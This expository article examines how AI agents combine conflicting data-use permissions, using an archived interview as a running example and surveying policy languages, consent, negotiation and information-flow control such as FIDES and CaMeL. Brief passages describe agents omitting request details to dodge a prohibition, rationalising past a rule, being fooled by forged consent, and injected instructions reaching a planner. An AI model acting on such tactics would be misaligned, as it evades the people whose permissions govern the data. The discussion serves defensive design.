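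Suppose the university's director can approve exceptions to the staff-only rule. Eli works at another partner institution, and a journalist has also asked for the summary.

- A is what Ana allows: {Chen reads, Chen emails Dana, Chen emails Eli}
- D is what the university prohibits: {Chen emails Dana, Chen emails Eli, Chen emails the journalist}
- X is what the director has approved: {Chen emails Dana, Chen emails the journalist}

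The archive could combine them as

(A − D) ∪ (A ∩ X)

A − D leaves {Chen reads}, since the university prohibits both emails that Ana allows. A ∩ X gives {Chen emails Dana}, the one approved exception that Ana also allows. The union of these two sets is {Chen reads, Chen emails Dana}. Eli gets nothing because the director hasn't approved that email. The journalist gets nothing, despite the director's approval, because Ana never allowed it and the university can't give permission on her behalf.

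An expression like this is short enough for a lawyer and a programmer to check together. But a set of permitted acts doesn't show whether a stakeholder refused an act or never mentioned it, because the act is missing either way. Ben's set contains quotation with credit but not summaries. If the archive intersected the result above with Ben's set, nothing would be left, and Chen couldn't even read the file. If it subtracted only what Ben prohibits, which is AI training, the result wouldn't change. The choice between intersection and subtraction therefore determines whether unmentioned acts are allowed by default, and whoever writes the expression should choose deliberately.

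### The rules that current systems choose

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a vocabulary for people to state how AI systems may use their files. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026; version 08, September) defines three categories: AI training, AI use (giving the file to a generative model when the user didn't supply it directly) and search. A statement can allow or disallow each category, and any category it leaves out is "unknown". When several statements cover the same file, a use is disallowed if any statement disallows it, allowed if at least one allows it and none disallows it, and unknown otherwise.

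This is deny-overrides with two qualifications. It applies only when there is no other way to resolve the conflict, and a contract that explicitly permits a use will probably prevail over a general statement against it. So if Ben disallowed AI training in his file's metadata and then sold a company a training licence, the company could rely on the licence. The draft doesn't specify how to handle "unknown". It also doesn't require anyone to follow the preferences, and according to a note at the front, its contents don't reflect the working group's consensus, in whole or in part. A developer can use it as a guide to the current proposals, but not as a settled standard.

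ODRL, the language used earlier to write the interview's three policies, lets a policy specify one of three strategies for conflicts. Under "perm", permissions prevail; under "prohibit", prohibitions prevail; and under "invalid", the default, any conflict voids the whole policy. If the university merged the three policies without choosing a strategy, the disagreement over Dana would also void Chen's permission to read the file and Ben's ban on AI training. The default does force someone to notice the conflict, provided the software stops when a policy is void instead of treating the data as unrestricted.

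Cedar, a policy language that Amazon released as open source in 2023, combines policies by a rule that users cannot change. It allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does, so it denies any request that matches no policy. This fixed rule makes Cedar policies easier to understand, because adding a permit can never override a forbid that somebody else wrote.

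*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for controlling agents while they work, starts from who must approve an action instead of who objects to it. Under all-of authority, every relevant party must have given approval and not withdrawn it, as when a purchase needs approval from a requester, a manager and the finance department. Under any-of authority, one qualified party is enough, as when any senior clinician can authorise an emergency exception. All-of is the default because, Besanson argues, an agent that proceeds on any one approval will carry out actions that others should also have had to approve. To use any-of, the system's designer must declare it explicitly and specify who qualifies.

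The table applies each rule to the same answers as before. The IETF draft covers only AI uses, so its row treats the answers as three statements about AI training. The SARC rows assume all three stakeholders count as relevant.

| Rule | Ana permits, Ben is silent, the university prohibits | Ana permits, the others are silent | All three are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF draft | Disallowed | Allowed | Unknown |
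| ODRL, "perm" | Permitted | Permitted | Depends on the software |
| ODRL, "prohibit" | Prohibited | Permitted | Depends on the software |
| ODRL, "invalid" | Merged policy void | Permitted | Depends on the software |
| Cedar | Denied | Allowed | Denied |
| SARC, all-of | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| SARC, any-of | Allowed, unless the prohibition is a hard constraint | Allowed | Blocked |

All-of authority is the strictest rule here, because silence has the same effect as refusal. Even if the university approved the email, Chen would still need approval from Ben, who may have no legal say over a summary in new words. The designer can avoid this by leaving Ben off the list of relevant parties for summaries, but then has to make the difficult judgement of who belongs on the list. Any-of authority is less permissive than it looks, because SARC checks constraints separately from authority,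 and one hard constraint blocks an action no matter who approved it.

Besanson also rules out letting the agents' language models settle conflicts as they arise. Either the designer must set the order of precedence in advance or the system must refer the conflict to a person, because an auditor can't check a compromise that agents reach in conversation. That seems right for Dana's email, where an agent trying to finish Chen's task could easily find a reason why the staff-only rule didn't apply.

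### Is one prohibition enough?

Most of these systems let one prohibition override any number of permissions, at least by default. The usual argument is that wrongly sharing data is harder to undo than wrongly refusing to share it. If the agent wrongly refuses, Chen can ask again tomorrow, and negotiation or a partial release may recover some of what was lost, but if it wrongly sends the email, nobody can make Dana forget what she has read. The argument is good when the objector is entitled to object, refusing does little harm, and the system knows about every objection, but each of these conditions can fail.

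Deny-overrides gives every objector a veto, whatever the basis of the objection. If Ana asked for a copy of her own interview, deny-overrides would let the staff-only rule override her legal right to one. On the open web, the system may not know who is objecting. Keller and Thomson point out that a preference in a site's robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors, can be traced only to the server. The person who runs the server may be passing on the author's wishes or may never have asked about them. The system should therefore check each objector's authority before combining policies, and leave out prohibitions that the objector has no power to impose.

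Refusing can also do harm. Ramli and colleagues illustrate XACML with a hospital where any doctor may read a patient's record but only the patient's own doctors may write in it. A doctor who treats someone in an emergency can read the record but can't add the treatment to it afterwards, so the next doctor will read a record that leaves out the emergency. Adding a rule that lets emergency doctors write wouldn't help, because the hospital combines the rules in that policy by deny-overrides and the old prohibition would still override it. Someone would have to rewrite the prohibition or put the exception where it takes precedence. If the system refuses in the case of Dana's email, Chen goes without a summary and Dana loses some time, so the condition holds well enough.

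The hardest condition to meet is that every objection reaches the system. Under deny-overrides, a permission combined with silence gives permission, so an unrecorded objection has no effect. Ana's sister, for example, has no policy, so any objection she has would be missed. The calculation may also omit rules attached to the agent rather than to the data, and these can conflict with all three stakeholders' policies. A recorded objection can also be lost through a technical fault. The IETF draft's format accepts only lower-case category names. If Ben wrote "Train-AI=n", the software would fail to read his statement and treat his preference as unknown. If the university's statement allowed training, the combined result would then be "allowed". Cedar skips any policy that causes an error during evaluation, so a faulty "forbid" has no effect, although Cedar has a checker that can catch many such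 faults in advance. XACML is safer here because deny-overrides returns Indeterminate when a policy that might have denied the request fails.

The agent can also hide an objection by leaving information out of its request. Crampton and Morisset call a policy monotonic if giving it less information never produces a better result for the person asking, and XACML policies aren't always monotonic. Suppose the agent wants to send the interview to a hosted service that trains its models on whatever it receives. If the request mentions the training, Ben's prohibition applies and the result is Deny. If the request leaves it out, the prohibition doesn't match and Ana's permission may be enough. The agent needn't be dishonest to leave it out, because it may never have read the service's terms. XACML lets a policy writer mark information as compulsory, so that leaving it out produces an error instead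 of a missed prohibition. The university should do this for the recipient, the purpose and the service's use of data, since many of the interview's terms depend on them.

### Duties that contradict each other

Deny-overrides chooses between permissions and prohibitions, but duties can contradict each other without producing a Deny. When the agent asks whether it may cite the interview, the university's policy permits citation with a duty to name the interviewee. Nobody prohibits citation itself, so the result is Permit. The agent runs into Ana's prohibition on disclosing her name only when it tries to carry out the duty. XACML normally requires the enforcement point to refuse if it can't carry out a duty that comes with a Permit, so here the agent sends the summary without the citation.

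Once Ana has withdrawn, no such solution is available for the file. Suppose the archivist asks the system whether the university may delete the interview. Ana requires it, but the university's seven-year rule prohibits it, so deny-overrides returns Deny. The archivist then asks whether the university may keep the interview. The university requires that, but Ana's demand for deletion in effect prohibits it, so the answer is again Deny. Both answers are correct under deny-overrides, but the university can't obey both.

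Permit-overrides does no better, because it allows both acts and leaves the archivist to pick one. Belnap's logic returns conflict for both questions, so the archivist at least learns that the problem is one of precedence, but the logic cannot set that precedence. SARC refers a deadlock between hard constraints to a person. Where several constraints need a person's attention, it ranks those from regulation above those from contracts, and both above an organisation's own operating rules. That ranking would favour Ana if the seven-year period is only office practice. If a statute sets the period, both claims come from regulation and the ranking cannot separate them, so someone has to read the statute.

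## What can an agent do when the strictest rule blocks too much?

While Chen's task involves only Ana's interview, a refusal costs Chen one summary. Suppose Chen now wants a joint summary of twenty interviews. Each has three stakeholders of its own, and each stakeholder has a 95% chance of permitting the use, whatever the others decide. If the agent treats the twenty interviews as a single item under deny-overrides, it needs all sixty permissions, and its chance of getting them is

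0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or about one in twenty-two. If it decides on each interview separately, it needs three permissions at a time. The chance of getting those is 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, so on average the agent can use 20 × 0.857, or about seventeen, of the interviews. Both methods obey every refusal, but deciding separately confines the effect of a refusal to the interview it concerns.

In practice, refusals tend to occur together. The university may have one rule for its whole collection, or the stakeholders in an interview may all follow the same lawyer's advice. The table shows how such links change the numbers when each stakeholder still has a 95% chance of giving permission.

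| How the stakeholders decide | Chance that all permit everything | Usable interviews, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All sixty independently | 5% | 17.1 |
| The university once for all twenty, the others independently | 12% | 17.1 |
| The three stakeholders in each interview always agree | 36% | 19.0 |
| The same three stakeholders once each for all twenty | 86% | 17.1 |

The average in the last row is misleading because the agent always gets either twenty interviews or none. In that case, deciding item by item makes no more interviews available. It helps most when refusals are scattered across the collection.

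Using only the permitted interviews requires nothing more from anyone, but it may distort the summary. If the interviewees who refused were the ones a factory treated worst, the remaining seventeen will make the factory look better than it was. The agent should therefore tell Chen how many interviews it left out. It should be more cautious about telling Chen who refused, because a refusal can also be revealing. Some tasks can't be done with only part of the data, such as comparing two accounts of the same meeting.

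### Changing the output

When the missing interviews matter, the agent may be able to produce something that every policy allows. It can redact details such as Ana's name, aggregate (report on the group instead of individuals), or credit Ben for a quotation without naming Ana. The staff-only rule is harder to satisfy this way. A joint summary reveals less about each interview than twenty separate summaries would, but it still draws on files that outsiders may not read. The university has to decide whether its rule covers such a summary.

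Researchers who study photo sharing disagree about whether to alter a photo when the people involved can't agree on sharing it. In *Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks* (2009), Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci rule out cropping and blurring because an altered picture is worth less to its owners. They add that removing one author's part of a joint document can make the rest unintelligible. In *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (2015), Such and Criado accept that blurring faces has a drawback but consider it a good fallback when the people in a photo can't agree. This kind of fallback suits Chen better than it suits a photographer, since a summary leaves out most of the interview anyway and seldom depends on a name.

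People rarely choose compromises such as a partial release themselves. *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 1,033 people about disputes over photos, 496 of whom had uploaded the photo and 537 of whom had a claim to a photo somebody else uploaded. Asked what they generally did after a photo caused a dispute, 68% of the uploaders mentioned removing it and only 3% mentioned restricting who could see it. Outcomes were mostly all or nothing, even when the two sides had discussed the matter. An agent could help simply by proposing a partial release, because it can draft several versions quickly.

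Somebody still has to check what each version reveals. Suppose the agent tells Dana that eight of the twenty interviewees had been in prison and, after Ana withdraws, that seven of the remaining nineteen had. If Dana knows that Ana withdrew, she can work out that Ana had been in prison.

### Asking the person whose refusal decides

If no version of the output satisfies everyone, the agent can ask for permission, usually from only a few people. With sixty independent answers, it should expect about three refusals. In 95% of the blocked interviews, only one of the three stakeholders will have refused. That refusal is decisive because reversing it would unblock the interview. For Dana's email, the university's refusal is decisive.

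Even a few questions can be too many if an agent keeps asking them. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three read permission prompts carefully and that 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The paper's system, ConLeash, reuses users' earlier answers. It let 41.9% of tool calls through without a prompt because they fell within limits the user had already approved. All 16 participants said they would trust ConLeash if it called for a prompt and a language model didn't.

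Reuse has limits, however. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. A standing rule requiring the agent to ask doesn't reduce the number of questions, because the user still has to decide every time.

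Jenkins and colleagues suggest that the agent ask only when it departs from the path the user expects, and that the user log in again for highly sensitive decisions, but they leave open where to set the threshold. An agent could reasonably ask when the answer could change the outcome and the action would be hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that users cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. Chen can inspect and delete a misjudged draft on the university's machines, but an email to Dana can't be undone.

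Ana is harder to ask than Chen because she isn't at the screen, and someone else may claim to speak for her. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) tests agents that guard a person's data against simulated attackers, whose tactics include forging messages in which the data subject seems to agree. One of its defences requires the agent to confirm consent with the data subject directly and not to accept claims of urgency, authority or second-hand consent. The archive should therefore contact Ana through details it already holds, and describe the use to her without recommending that she approve it.

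Asking can also require the archive to collect more data. *When Forcing Collaboration is the Most Sensible Choice* notes that if a system makes uploaders get everyone's agreement first, it must link the content to the identities of the people in it. To ask Ana's sister, the archive would have to find out who she is and record that the interview discusses her.

### Can a prediction replace the question?

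Wu and colleagues tried to ask users fewer questions by predicting their answers. They showed 205 participants scenarios in which an AI assistant would share the participant's data with a tool, such as a travel-booking service. Participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". The prediction system gave a language model each user's earlier decisions, along with facts such as age and attitude to privacy, and added recommendations based on similar users' decisions. The researchers tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 of the participants.

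| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all decisions | 85.1% |
| Accuracy on the quarter of decisions where the system was most confident | 94.4% |
| Accuracy with no earlier decisions by the user | 66.9% |
| Refusals that the system predicted as permissions | 15.2% |
| Permissions that the system predicted as refusals | 14.8% |

About 69% of the decisions granted permission, so a program that always predicted "yes" would have been more accurate than the system without a history, but it would have overridden every refusal. Accuracy was lowest for data on which people disagree, with 59.1% for payment details compared with 100% for hobbies and interests. For one user, who was generous in some areas of life and guarded in others, accuracy was 49%.

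The test also left out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues tested predictions only for "always" and "never" answers, but on average more than half of participants' answers included "ask me next time". People who choose that option want to be asked rather than have their answer predicted.

A prediction can sometimes replace consent from the agent's own user. Chen can switch the feature on, review and correct its decisions, and switch it off. Chen's choice to delegate then authorizes each decision, and the accuracy figures help Chen judge whether delegating is wise, which it probably is for minor, reversible matters.

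The best argument for going further is that people often consent carelessly. Someone who clicks "Always Allow" to dismiss a prompt hasn't thought about the question, and a good model may come closer to what that person wants than the click does. But a model that learns from careless decisions will repeat them. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study shared data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed a tool needed it.

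None of this justifies treating a prediction as Ana's consent. She hasn't delegated anything to Chen's agent and won't see its guesses, and if it guesses wrong, she suffers the harm while Chen gets the summary. Wu and colleagues tested only predictions of users' decisions about their own data. Even a perfect prediction that Ana would agree isn't agreement, and consent under the GDPR requires a statement or other clear affirmative act. If the agent predicts that she would refuse, it can safely drop the idea without troubling her, but if it predicts that she would agree, somebody still has to ask her.

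### Negotiating over a shared photo

If one person can grant permission, the agent only needs to ask. When stakeholders on both sides care about the outcome, they may have to bargain. Much of the research on this kind of bargaining concerns social media photos, which often show several people although only the uploader controls who sees them. Such and Criado designed a mediator program that compares what everyone in the photo wants and proposes a settlement.

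Each person lists the groups of friends who may see the photo and any individual exceptions. The mediator converts the lists into a yes or no for each viewer. If two people give different answers for the same viewer, it holds the photo back and estimates how willing each person is to give way.

The estimate uses the strength of friendships on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 5 (best friend). The mediator first estimates how sensitive the photo is to each person. For each of that person's groups it finds the most distant friend who may see the photo, or uses 5 if nobody in the group may. The average across groups is the sensitivity, S. It then estimates how important the disputed viewer is, I, as the difference between the figure for the viewer's group and the person's own tie to the viewer. For a viewer who is in none of the groups, it uses S in place of the group's figure. Willingness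 to give way is

W = ½ × [(5 − I)/(5 + I) + (5 − S)/(5 + S)]

which is 1 when both I and S are zero and 0 when both are five. The mediator treats anything above 0.5 as high.

In Such and Criado's example, Alice and Bob are in a photo together. Alice has one group of friends and wants to show the photo to Charlie (tie 4) and Dan (tie 2) but not to Eve (tie 1). Bob wants to show it to all three of them, and to Frank, who is a stranger to Alice. Dan is the most distant friend Alice allows, so S = 2, and for Eve I = 2 − 1 = 1. Alice's willingness to let Eve see the photo is therefore ½ × (4/6 + 3/7), or about 0.55.

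| Viewer | Alice | Her willingness | Bob | His willingness | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | Refuse | 0.55 | Share | 0.38 | Share |
| Frank | Refuse | 0.43 | Share | 0.67 | Refuse |

The values Such and Criado print for Bob, 0.34 and 0.71, don't follow from their formulas, but this doesn't change the proposals. When everyone is willing to give way, the mediator follows the majority, and the uploader's extra vote breaks a tie. When only one side is unwilling, that side prevails, as Bob does over Eve. When people on both sides are unwilling, the mediator proposes not to share, on the principle that friends don't want to harm each other. The proposal takes effect only if everyone accepts it; otherwise they have to work it out themselves.

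Such and Criado tested the mediator with 50 people, giving each of them ten photos, for a total of 500 situations. Participants imagined being a particular person in the photo and chose who should see it. They were then told that others in the photo disagreed about one viewer and were asked whether they would give way. The mediator's estimates matched their answers most often, followed by a veto for anyone who objected, majority voting, and letting the uploader decide. The veto's second place suggests that people often respect a friend's objection, but the mediator also identified cases where the objector didn't much mind.

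The participants only imagined a dispute, and the study measured whether they would concede, not whether they would be content with the result. The method would also be hard to apply to an archive. An archive has no list of Ana's friends from which to estimate what matters to her, and the university's strict policy may reflect a lawyer's caution more than any strong interest in this interview. Such and Criado suggest that users could choose to accept every proposal automatically. That may be fine for holiday photos, but for Ana's name it would again replace consent with an estimate.

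### Votes, bids and exaggeration

Any method that gives more weight to stronger feelings encourages people to exaggerate. If Alice pretends that she wants only Charlie to see the photo, her estimated willingness to compromise over Eve drops from 0.55 to 0.18, so the mediator finds both sides unwilling and keeps the photo from Eve. Exaggerating also works against Alice here, because Dan, whom she was happy to include, loses access too. A plain yes-or-no vote removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it lets two people who hardly care outvote a third whom the photo could harm.

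The problem may be worse when a language model mediates. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that models without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording. If so, writing "under no circumstances" could help the university more than giving a good reason.

Auctions are meant to discourage exaggeration by charging for it. In Squicciarini and colleagues' design, the co-owners of a photo bid for the privacy setting they prefer, and the setting with the highest total wins. Suppose that sending the summary to Dana is worth 6 credits to Ana and 3 to Ben, and keeping it in the university is worth 7 to the university. Honest bids favour sending it by 9 to 7. If bids were free, the university could reverse the result by bidding 20.

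Their design therefore includes a Clarke tax, under which anyone whose bid changes the result pays the value the others lose from that change. If the university bids 20 and wins, it pays the 9 credits of value that Ana and Ben lose. The outcome is worth only 7 to the university, so overbidding leaves it 2 credits worse off. If everyone bids honestly, Ana and Ben win. Ana pays 7 − 3 = 4 credits and Ben pays 7 − 6 = 1, and both still gain.

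The tax doesn't deter people who cooperate. If Ana and Ben agree to bid 100 each, neither bid alone changes the result, so they win and pay nothing. Ulusoy and Yolum (2021) warn that a group can use this weakness to ignore the same person's privacy repeatedly. They also find it impractical to expect users to bid on every post, so their earlier system, described in *PANO* (2018), has software agents bid for them.

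*Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (Aydin, Ulusoy and colleagues, 2025) tested how people behave in such an auction. Forty participants each bid on 16 group pictures that included their own photo, while a program bid for the three other people. After the first round, participants saw what the others wanted and could change their minds. In 101 cases, participants who were winning kept their choice even though most of the group disagreed. Some gave way to protect others, and participants switched from sharing to not sharing in 36 of 640 cases, compared with 16 switches the other way. The game rewarded participants for winning, which may have made them more stubborn than they would be among friends. It also made winners pay their own bids plus a fixed tax of 5 credits if they had changed the result, so anyone who expected to win had a reason to bid less. In 122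 cases, participants who were winning lowered their bids.

Bids have other drawbacks as a measure of what matters to people. Such and Criado point out that someone who has saved up many credits can dictate the outcome. *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media* (2014) objects that the winning bid alone determines who gets access, so the auction doesn't accommodate everyone's preferences. A bid can also reveal information. If Ana bids heavily to keep one passage secret, everyone learns that the passage is sensitive. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (2010) proves that, in general, no mechanism that asks people to state their price for privacy can compensate them for what that price discloses. Bargaining through agents carries a similar risk. *MAGPIE* (2025) observes that agents working together must share enough to reach their goal while protecting private data. An agent that explains why Ana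 wants to stay anonymous may give away what she wanted to hide.

### Emergencies

Sometimes an agent has no time to ask for an exception. Suppose Ana is unconscious in hospital, and a friend remembers that in the interview she described a drug that once nearly killed her. The doctor isn't on the university's staff, but Ana could die if the agent waits for an exception.

Many hospital record systems provide "break-glass" access for such cases. A clinician who is normally denied access can get it immediately by giving a reason, and the system logs the access for later review. An archive could do the same. The agent would find the passage and release only the name of the drug, and the university would tell Ana what happened as soon as she recovered.

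A person should authorise the override. If the agent could declare an emergency itself, anyone who persuaded it that a request was urgent could get any file. Someone else should review the override afterwards. Review can deter abuse and expose a bad rule, but it can't take information back, so an override is justified only to prevent a serious and immediate harm that outweighs the disclosure, and Chen's deadline doesn't meet that standard.

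### Claims that are not for trading

Parties can legitimately bargain away only what is theirs to give up. The university can trade away its staff-only rule, but the parties cannot agree to something a statute forbids or give up the interests of Ana's absent sister. *Harness-MU* (2026), a control system for agents that serve several users, reflects this distinction by giving more weight to the preferences of users with more authority, but only within fixed privacy limits. An agent could use this weighting to decide how long a joint summary should be, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to disclose Ana's name, because Ana has no rank at the university.

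Someone who has the right to give permission may still not be free to refuse it. Suppose Ana is seeking asylum and thinks the university could help her case. If its agent asks her to let Dana's institution use more of the interview, she may agree out of fear. Jenkins and colleagues caution that people outside marginalised groups can also become more vulnerable as they come to trust and depend on an agent. The agent shouldn't offer Ana anything in exchange for her agreement or ask again if she refuses. Someone with no stake in the project should explain the choice to her.

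Refusals can also hurt people, often the people the rules protect. *PrivacyBench* (2025), a test of personalised AI assistants, counts both leaking information and withholding it from someone entitled to it as failures. If Ana gave the interview so that others would know how a detention centre had treated her, an archive that withholds it to protect her is overruling her. This is a good reason to ask her whether she wants it shared, with support if she wants it, rather than treat her vulnerability as an automatic bar. The agent still shouldn't decide for her that being heard is worth the risk, or override a refusal she has already given. Where a law or house rule is the obstacle, the agent can count the requests it blocks and report the total to whoever has the power to change it.

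## What permissions apply when data is combined?

To ask the right person for an exception, an agent must know whose terms cover the text it wants to send. The archive holds the terms for the interview file. But a summary that draws on the interview, Chen's emails and a project plan is a new text, and somebody has to work out which of its sources' terms apply to it.

Information-flow control automates this by attaching a label to each piece of data, carrying the label along when a program copies or processes the data, and checking the label before anything leaves the system.

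The simplest scheme has two labels, public and secret. Public data may flow into a secret file, but secret data may not flow into a public one. If a program combines a public fact with a secret one, the result is secret. The operation that works out the combined label is called the join, written ⊔, and it gives the least restrictive label that still respects both inputs. A more informative label lists the people who may read the data. Data may then flow only to places where every reader is on the list, and the join of two lists is their overlap:

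{Chen, Dana, Eli} ⊔ {Chen, Dana, the journalist} = {Chen, Dana}

### Labels that record who set them

A plain list of readers doesn't record who imposed each limit, so nobody can tell whom to ask for an exception. The decentralized label model, which Myers and Liskov (1997) set out in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, adds this information. Each label has one part for every owner, meaning everyone whose data went into the item, and each part lists the readers that owner allows. Suppose the archive takes Ana's and Ben's terms to allow both Chen and Dana to read a summary of the whole interview. The university allows only Chen, so the label is

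```
Ana:         Chen, Dana
Ben:         Chen, Dana
university:  Chen
```

The summary may go only to people on every owner's list:

{Chen, Dana} ∩ {Chen, Dana} ∩ {Chen} = {Chen}

Deny-overrides would also have kept the summary from Dana, but the label keeps the three lists separate, which matters when an owner changes their mind. Relaxing a label is called declassification, and in this model an owner can add readers only to their own list.

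| Change to the label | Who may receive the summary |
|---|---|
| None | Chen |
| Ana and Ben both add Eli | Chen |
| The university adds Dana | Chen and Dana |
| The university adds Dana and the journalist | Chen and Dana |

Ana and Ben have already admitted Dana, so only the university still needs to admit her. The university can't admit the journalist, because Ana and Ben haven't. If the label had stored only the merged list, {Chen}, the university could not have lifted its own restriction without someone checking what Ana and Ben had allowed.

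The university can also limit its exception to this one summary. In Myers and Liskov's model, a value's label never changes, and relaxing the restrictions creates a copy with a new label. Dana can therefore receive the summary without gaining access to the interview.

When a program combines two items, the result keeps every owner from both. An owner who appears in both labels allows only the readers on both of their lists:

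owners(L₁ ⊔ L₂) = owners(L₁) ∪ owners(L₂)

readers(L₁ ⊔ L₂, o) = readers(L₁, o) ∩ readers(L₂, o)

Here o is any owner, and an owner missing from one label counts as allowing everyone under that label. Suppose Chen adds a second interview, with Femi, and Femi and the university both allow Chen and Eli to read it. For a summary of both interviews, the university's list is {Chen} ∩ {Chen, Eli} = {Chen}, and Femi becomes a fourth owner. Even if the university now allows Dana, she can't read the summary until Femi allows her too.

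The agent itself doesn't have to be on anyone's list. In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov don't count processing by any program as a release, and they check data only when it leaves the system. They assume that the owners trust the machine doing the work. If Chen's agent sends the interview to a hosted model on a machine the owners don't trust, the text has left the system, and the hosting company would need to be on all three lists.

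Declassification still requires somebody's judgement. In Myers and Liskov's example of a medical study, patients let a program called an extractor act on their behalf to remove identifying details and replace their label with one that the researchers control. The researchers then run a statistics package from an outside company, which has its own confidential database. They add the company as a reader but not as an owner, so the package can use the data but can't release it. The results carry both the researchers' and the company's restrictions, and each must relax its own before the public can see the results. The labels ensure that nobody relaxes anybody else's terms, but the patients still have to trust that the extractor has removed enough detail to hide their identities.

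Labels also need translating when data moves to an organisation with a different scheme. *Secure Information Flow Connections* (Bhardwaj and Prasad, 2020) considers a university and its colleges, each with its own ranking of labels. If data flows only one way, the translation just has to preserve the ranking, so that the stricter of two labels never becomes the looser one. When data flows both ways, that isn't enough, because a document might go out and come back with a weaker label than it started with. The paper gives conditions that prevent this. The university and Dana's institution would need to agree on translations that meet these conditions before exchanging drafts.

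### Messages to a group

Many messages have several recipients, and some of them may not be entitled to everything in the message. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply a simple rule to emails and group chats. If S is the set of people who may read the data and R is the set of people who will receive it, the agent may send the message only if

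R ⊆ S

If R = {Chen, Dana} and S = {Chen}, the agent can't post the summary in a chat that Chen and Dana share, even if Chen asked the question there. The same rule would have stopped the chief financial officer's agent in the first section from announcing salaries to a whole channel.

The agent can send Chen the full summary privately and post a shorter answer in the chat. But it should write the shorter answer from material that everyone in the chat is allowed to read, because a shortened version of the full summary would still derive from the interview. The list of recipients also has to be complete. If the chat shows old messages to new members, a check at the time of sending will miss anyone who joins later.

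### Why labels grow in a language model

In an ordinary program, a label can follow each value separately. If a program reads Ana's interview into one variable and the time of a lunch into another, program analysis can show that only the lunch time went into an email. A language model processes its whole context together, so any part of the context may affect any part of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, a system has to treat the output as carrying the labels of all the inputs. Labels then build up until they cover everything, a problem known as label explosion.

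Here is how that might happen to Chen's agent in one morning:

| The agent reads | Who may read that item | Who may receive what the agent writes next |
|---|---|---|
| The public catalogue | Anyone | Anyone |
| A project plan | Chen, Dana, Eli | Chen, Dana, Eli |
| The interview | Chen | Chen |
| A newspaper article | Anyone | Chen |

After the third row, the agent can't email Dana about lunch. A rule based on the order of calls would have blocked that email too, and labels also block it as long as everything passes through one context.

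Programmers met this problem before language models. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) describes LIO, a programming library that gives a running program a single current label, which rises with everything the program reads. LIO can limit the rise in two ways. The first is a clearance, a ceiling that the current label may not pass. If Chen sets the clearance so that everything the agent writes can still go to Dana, the agent can't open the interview at all. The second is to keep a value sealed with its own label, so the program can store it and pass it on without reading it. The current label rises only if the program opens the value.

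Some researchers hope to identify which inputs actually affected an answer. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone so that it can carry a looser label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much information an output contains about each source, or removing an input to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. These methods could remove unnecessary restrictions from the email about lunch. They suit confidential data less well when they ignore influence below some threshold, because a leak can be as small as Ana's name, which is only a few letters long.

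### Keeping the text away from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies the idea of a sealed value to agents. Its main model, the planner, decides which tools to call. The planner doesn't have to read the interview to get it summarised:

1. The planner asks to read the file. The interview's label is stricter than that of the planner's context, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
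2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of the variable. FIDES puts the summary in a new variable with the same restrictions.
3. The planner asks to email the new variable. A policy engine, which is ordinary code, compares its label with the recipients. Chen passes and Dana doesn't.

The planner hasn't seen the interview, so it can still email Dana about lunch. If it needs to read the text to decide what to do next, it can open the variable, but doing so raises the planner's label.

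A middle course is to have the second model answer only yes or no, or choose from a short list. FIDES can record this limit in the answer's label, and a policy can treat such answers more leniently. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions into the planner. But it can still reveal a secret, such as whether Ana has been in prison, so an archive shouldn't relax its confidentiality rules just because an answer is short.

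CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also splits the work between two models. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes how one model turns the user's request into a program, while another reads untrusted text but can't change that program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has its own policy for checking that record. These policies can express more than a simple ranking of labels can, but the protection depends on how well each tool's policy is written. CaMeL is also stricter than FIDES about planning. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planner open a variable, subject to any restrictions that result.

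Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The table gives the percentage that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

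With label checks on, the ordinary agent lost most of its usefulness in two of the four areas, and FIDES recovered part of the loss. FIDES did worse on travel because the policies already allowed most of those tasks and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old, so current ones would probably lose less. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against any design, after Costa and colleagues removed the cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

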